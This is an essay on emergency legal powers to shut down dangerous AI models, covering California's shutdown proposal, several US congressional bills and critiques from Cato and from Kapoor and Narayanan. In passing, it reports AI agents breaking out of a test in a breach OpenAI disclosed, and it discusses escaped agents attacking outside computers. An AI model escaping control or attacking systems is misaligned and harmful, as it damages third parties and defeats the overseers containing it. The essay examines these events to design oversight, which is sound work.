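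Voluntary commitments can still help, as Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview showed. But an accord is least reliable when a company disagrees with officials about the danger or expects a rival to keep going, and those are the cases that matter most. An accord's auditors may also be too close to the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues.

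### What a prepared power needs

A legislature can also complete most of the authorisation step before an emergency by giving an official a power they can use only if certain events occur. Such a power needs a defined trigger, a named decision-maker, a tested procedure and an expiry date.

The *trigger* is the set of facts that allows the official to act. A trigger based on past harm is easy to verify but comes too late to prevent the first disaster. One based on "imminent" danger comes earlier, but somebody has to judge the danger under pressure, and a court may disagree. A third option is a measured capability, which IFP proposes for automated AI research, where models do the work of improving AI. Officials would decide beforehand, after careful analysis, which activities are likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed the threshold, the government would encourage it to shift people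 and computing power towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI more widely. IFP suggests that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on such a threshold, because those who expect slow progress expect nobody to reach it.

Preparation includes naming the decision-maker. The Federal Reserve's chairman spent part of the summer asking around the government for access to Mythos without getting a clear answer about who could grant it.

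The *procedure* has to work technically as well as legally. An order to shut down a model is useless if the developer can't find every copy, or if switching it off also stops a hospital's booking system. According to TechRound, an amendment proposed in the UK would require data centre operators to have systems that can carry out a shutdown order and to take part in emergency exercises. Operators would get notice wherever possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court. An order to a data centre could stop an open-weight model running there, which an order to the original developer could not, but it would not affect copies abroad or on private machines.

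An *expiry date* forces somebody to look at the evidence again. The June order on Anthropic's models had none.

Regulators are also better prepared for an emergency if they already know about the model involved. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes China's rules for public-facing generative AI, which require providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The paper presents this oversight as a foundation for emergency preparedness. Part of the oversight is unrelated to catastrophic risk, since providers must also show that their models uphold "core socialist values". But in an emergency, Chinese officials would at least know which company to call and what it had told them earlier.

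### California's shutdown proposal

On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI laws. They met the deadline with advice from four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies AI and law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

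The shutdown power has most of the four features. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Turkey's Anadolu news agency, reports that the power could be used when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

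State officials would use the power when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down, so the procedure would already be tested. The weak point is that the power ends "when the danger has passed." Somebody has to declare that it has, and officials who have just shut down a major product may be slow to do so. A fixed end date would put the burden on those who want to extend the shutdown.

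The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents companies must report. Widening the range probably matters more, because a 48-hour deadline has no effect on incidents that companies don't have to report. The state might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting them hire their own, which would ease the pressure that Saurous described.

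None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. If a bill introduced on the first day took as long as SB 53, he would sign it in late August 2027. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by about as much as they have recently, they would by then have caught up with the closed models of late 2026, and a Californian shutdown order couldn't recall models that had already been released. The law would still be useful against the systems companies were then running in their own data centres.

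Building the institutions takes longer than passing the law. Newsom had already signed bills in September to create a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. His order sped up both, but Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the faster deadlines as 1 May 2027 for the verifiers' application criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. The December deadline is more than 14 months after the order.

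### Bills in Congress

In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) described three AI bills in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. More have followed in both chambers. Three House bills would give the federal government powers it could use quickly.

| Bill | New power | When it applies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
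| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | After a "covered incident" | In committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use | If it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | One of its two authors is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews models before release | Every covered model | In committee since November |

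The first bill comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their most powerful systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules, and companies would have 15 days to report an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

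Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The agents broke out of a test, and OpenAI had not released the model. The bill may also miss new models, because it covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If "system" means an individual model, a new release would have no revenue from the previous year, so the law would not cover the models that cause sudden jumps.

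The FRONTIER Act's emergency power reaches further because it also covers development and internal use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments among the bill's requirements. The obstacle is the bill's effect on state laws. As introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, it would have barred states from imposing new duties in these areas. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan now wants to keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one, but Obernolte has not yet agreed. The outcome affects how quickly rules can change, because if Congress had passed the original version, California could not have strengthened its incident reporting this winter.

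The third bill deals with the risk that the government is slow. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model before release, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would keep an understaffed agency from blocking every release through delay, but it would also let dangerous models through without a finished review. The rule's protection would therefore depend on how many qualified people the NSA could assign. Two months is also longer than the median model has recently spent in the lead, so companies would have good reason to oppose the extension.

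Trump would probably veto all three bills if Congress passed them in roughly their present form, since he has resisted binding rules on AI. Democrats won the November elections and, by Lau and colleagues' count, will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. That would be much harder, even though several Republicans have written AI safety bills of their own.

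80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on global problems, suggests putting AI measures into bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. It calls funding for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, an obvious candidate. Congress can also question company staff under oath without the president's signature. Lieu hopes to pass his bill before the old Congress ends on 3 January. But in early December AP found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final law, or on whether it should override state laws.

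Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects it will take another shock to produce a majority large enough to override a veto. He wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think, because willingness to act could rise tenfold or more in the weeks after a disaster. The flu bill that UK officials drafted after Exercise Cygnus, and had ready when COVID-19 arrived, supports his view. But panicked legislators may adopt whichever draft is most readily available, and the strictest drafts now include open-ended bans. Drafters would therefore do well to include limits on the powers their bills grant.

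### Could the powers outlast the emergency?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that fear of AI will make emergency declarations normal before there has been an emergency. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks. These laws often define a disaster as any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. A governor could use these powers in an AI incident.

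During COVID-19, Michigan and Pennsylvania curbed their governors' emergency powers only after the governors had used them, when the debate over limits had become a debate about lockdowns. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature renewed them.

To avoid a repeat, Cato recommends requiring a governor to have objective findings before declaring an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need another vote and new evidence, and the law would bar the use of the most sweeping emergency powers in AI emergencies.

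Courts may not be enough to limit emergency powers. A lecture published by LawAI argues that AI crises will expand presidential power because judges have deferred to the executive in emergencies from the Civil War to the aftermath of 11 September 2001. That is a reason to prefer an expiry date, which takes effect without anyone having to win a lawsuit. California's proposal relies on judicial review, and by Cato's standards, adding a legislative vote would improve it.

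Cato's objection is much stronger against vague powers than against powers prepared in advance. Officials who lack a suitable power in an emergency usually stretch an old one, as the Commerce Department did in June when it treated remote use of a model as an export. A narrow law passed in calm conditions could leave less room for abuse than existing laws do. Cato more or less accepts this, since it wants legislators to write the rules now and says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of an emergency.

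Two of the safeguards could still be awkward in practice. An independent body may need a week or two to test a model, while an escaped agent can do its damage in a day. A law could solve this by allowing a first order of perhaps three days on weaker evidence and requiring an independent finding for any extension. Holding a vote within 14 days could also be difficult, because legislators may be away. California's were away from Sacramento for much of this autumn, when the state was dealing with the summer's incidents, and would have had to be recalled. A law that requires such a vote should also settle who recalls legislators and whether they can vote remotely.

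### Stronger defences instead of emergency powers?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise a more basic objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that governments should invest in *resilience*, society's ability to withstand misuse of AI, instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation.

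They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. The June order had all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such restrictions because they think they would achieve little. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they worked partly because uranium enrichment is hard to hide or replace. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the methods are well known and competitors catch up within months. A government that wanted to contain a capability would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps researchers' movements, and repeat this for each new technology. If restrictions can delay the spread of a capability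 by a few months at most, Kapoor and Narayanan think the urgent task is to prepare for when it is widely available.

The measured lags of open-weight models support that premise. Their account of why governments neglect resilience is also persuasive. Repairing the software of thousands of hospitals takes money, staff and years of administrative work, while an order to an AI company costs the treasury almost nothing. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, who co-wrote the American AI Security Act, wants more staff and money for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and that Senate appropriators proposed some in November.

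But the slowness of ordinary administration also counts against relying on resilience alone. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers are not held back by slow organisational adoption. If a capability arrives before the hospitals are ready, a restriction that delays wider access by four months gives them that long to install repairs, provided they use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild form of this argument, that voluntary testing before release could give defenders a head start if the government does it well.

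IFP warns that some fields may favour the attacker so much that nobody can develop or deploy a defence in time. Its main example is biology, where models can already design working viral genomes and help troubleshoot complicated laboratory procedures. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but developing a new vaccine in 2020 took most of a year, even with almost unlimited funding. IFP also recommends investing in protections such as better ventilation and stockpiles of masks, which would reduce the damage from any airborne disease but take years to put in place.

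An AI system outside its developer's control is another hard case for the resilience argument. Kapoor and Narayanan are mostly concerned with misuse, where somebody else uses a company's tool to do harm. When a company's own agents are attacking outside computers, the company is directly responsible and the harm is already happening. An order to switch the agents off, under a law that legislators passed beforehand, would have none of the three features that make an intervention extraordinary. This kind of shutdown power is the easiest to defend, so legislators who can't agree on any other powers could start with it.
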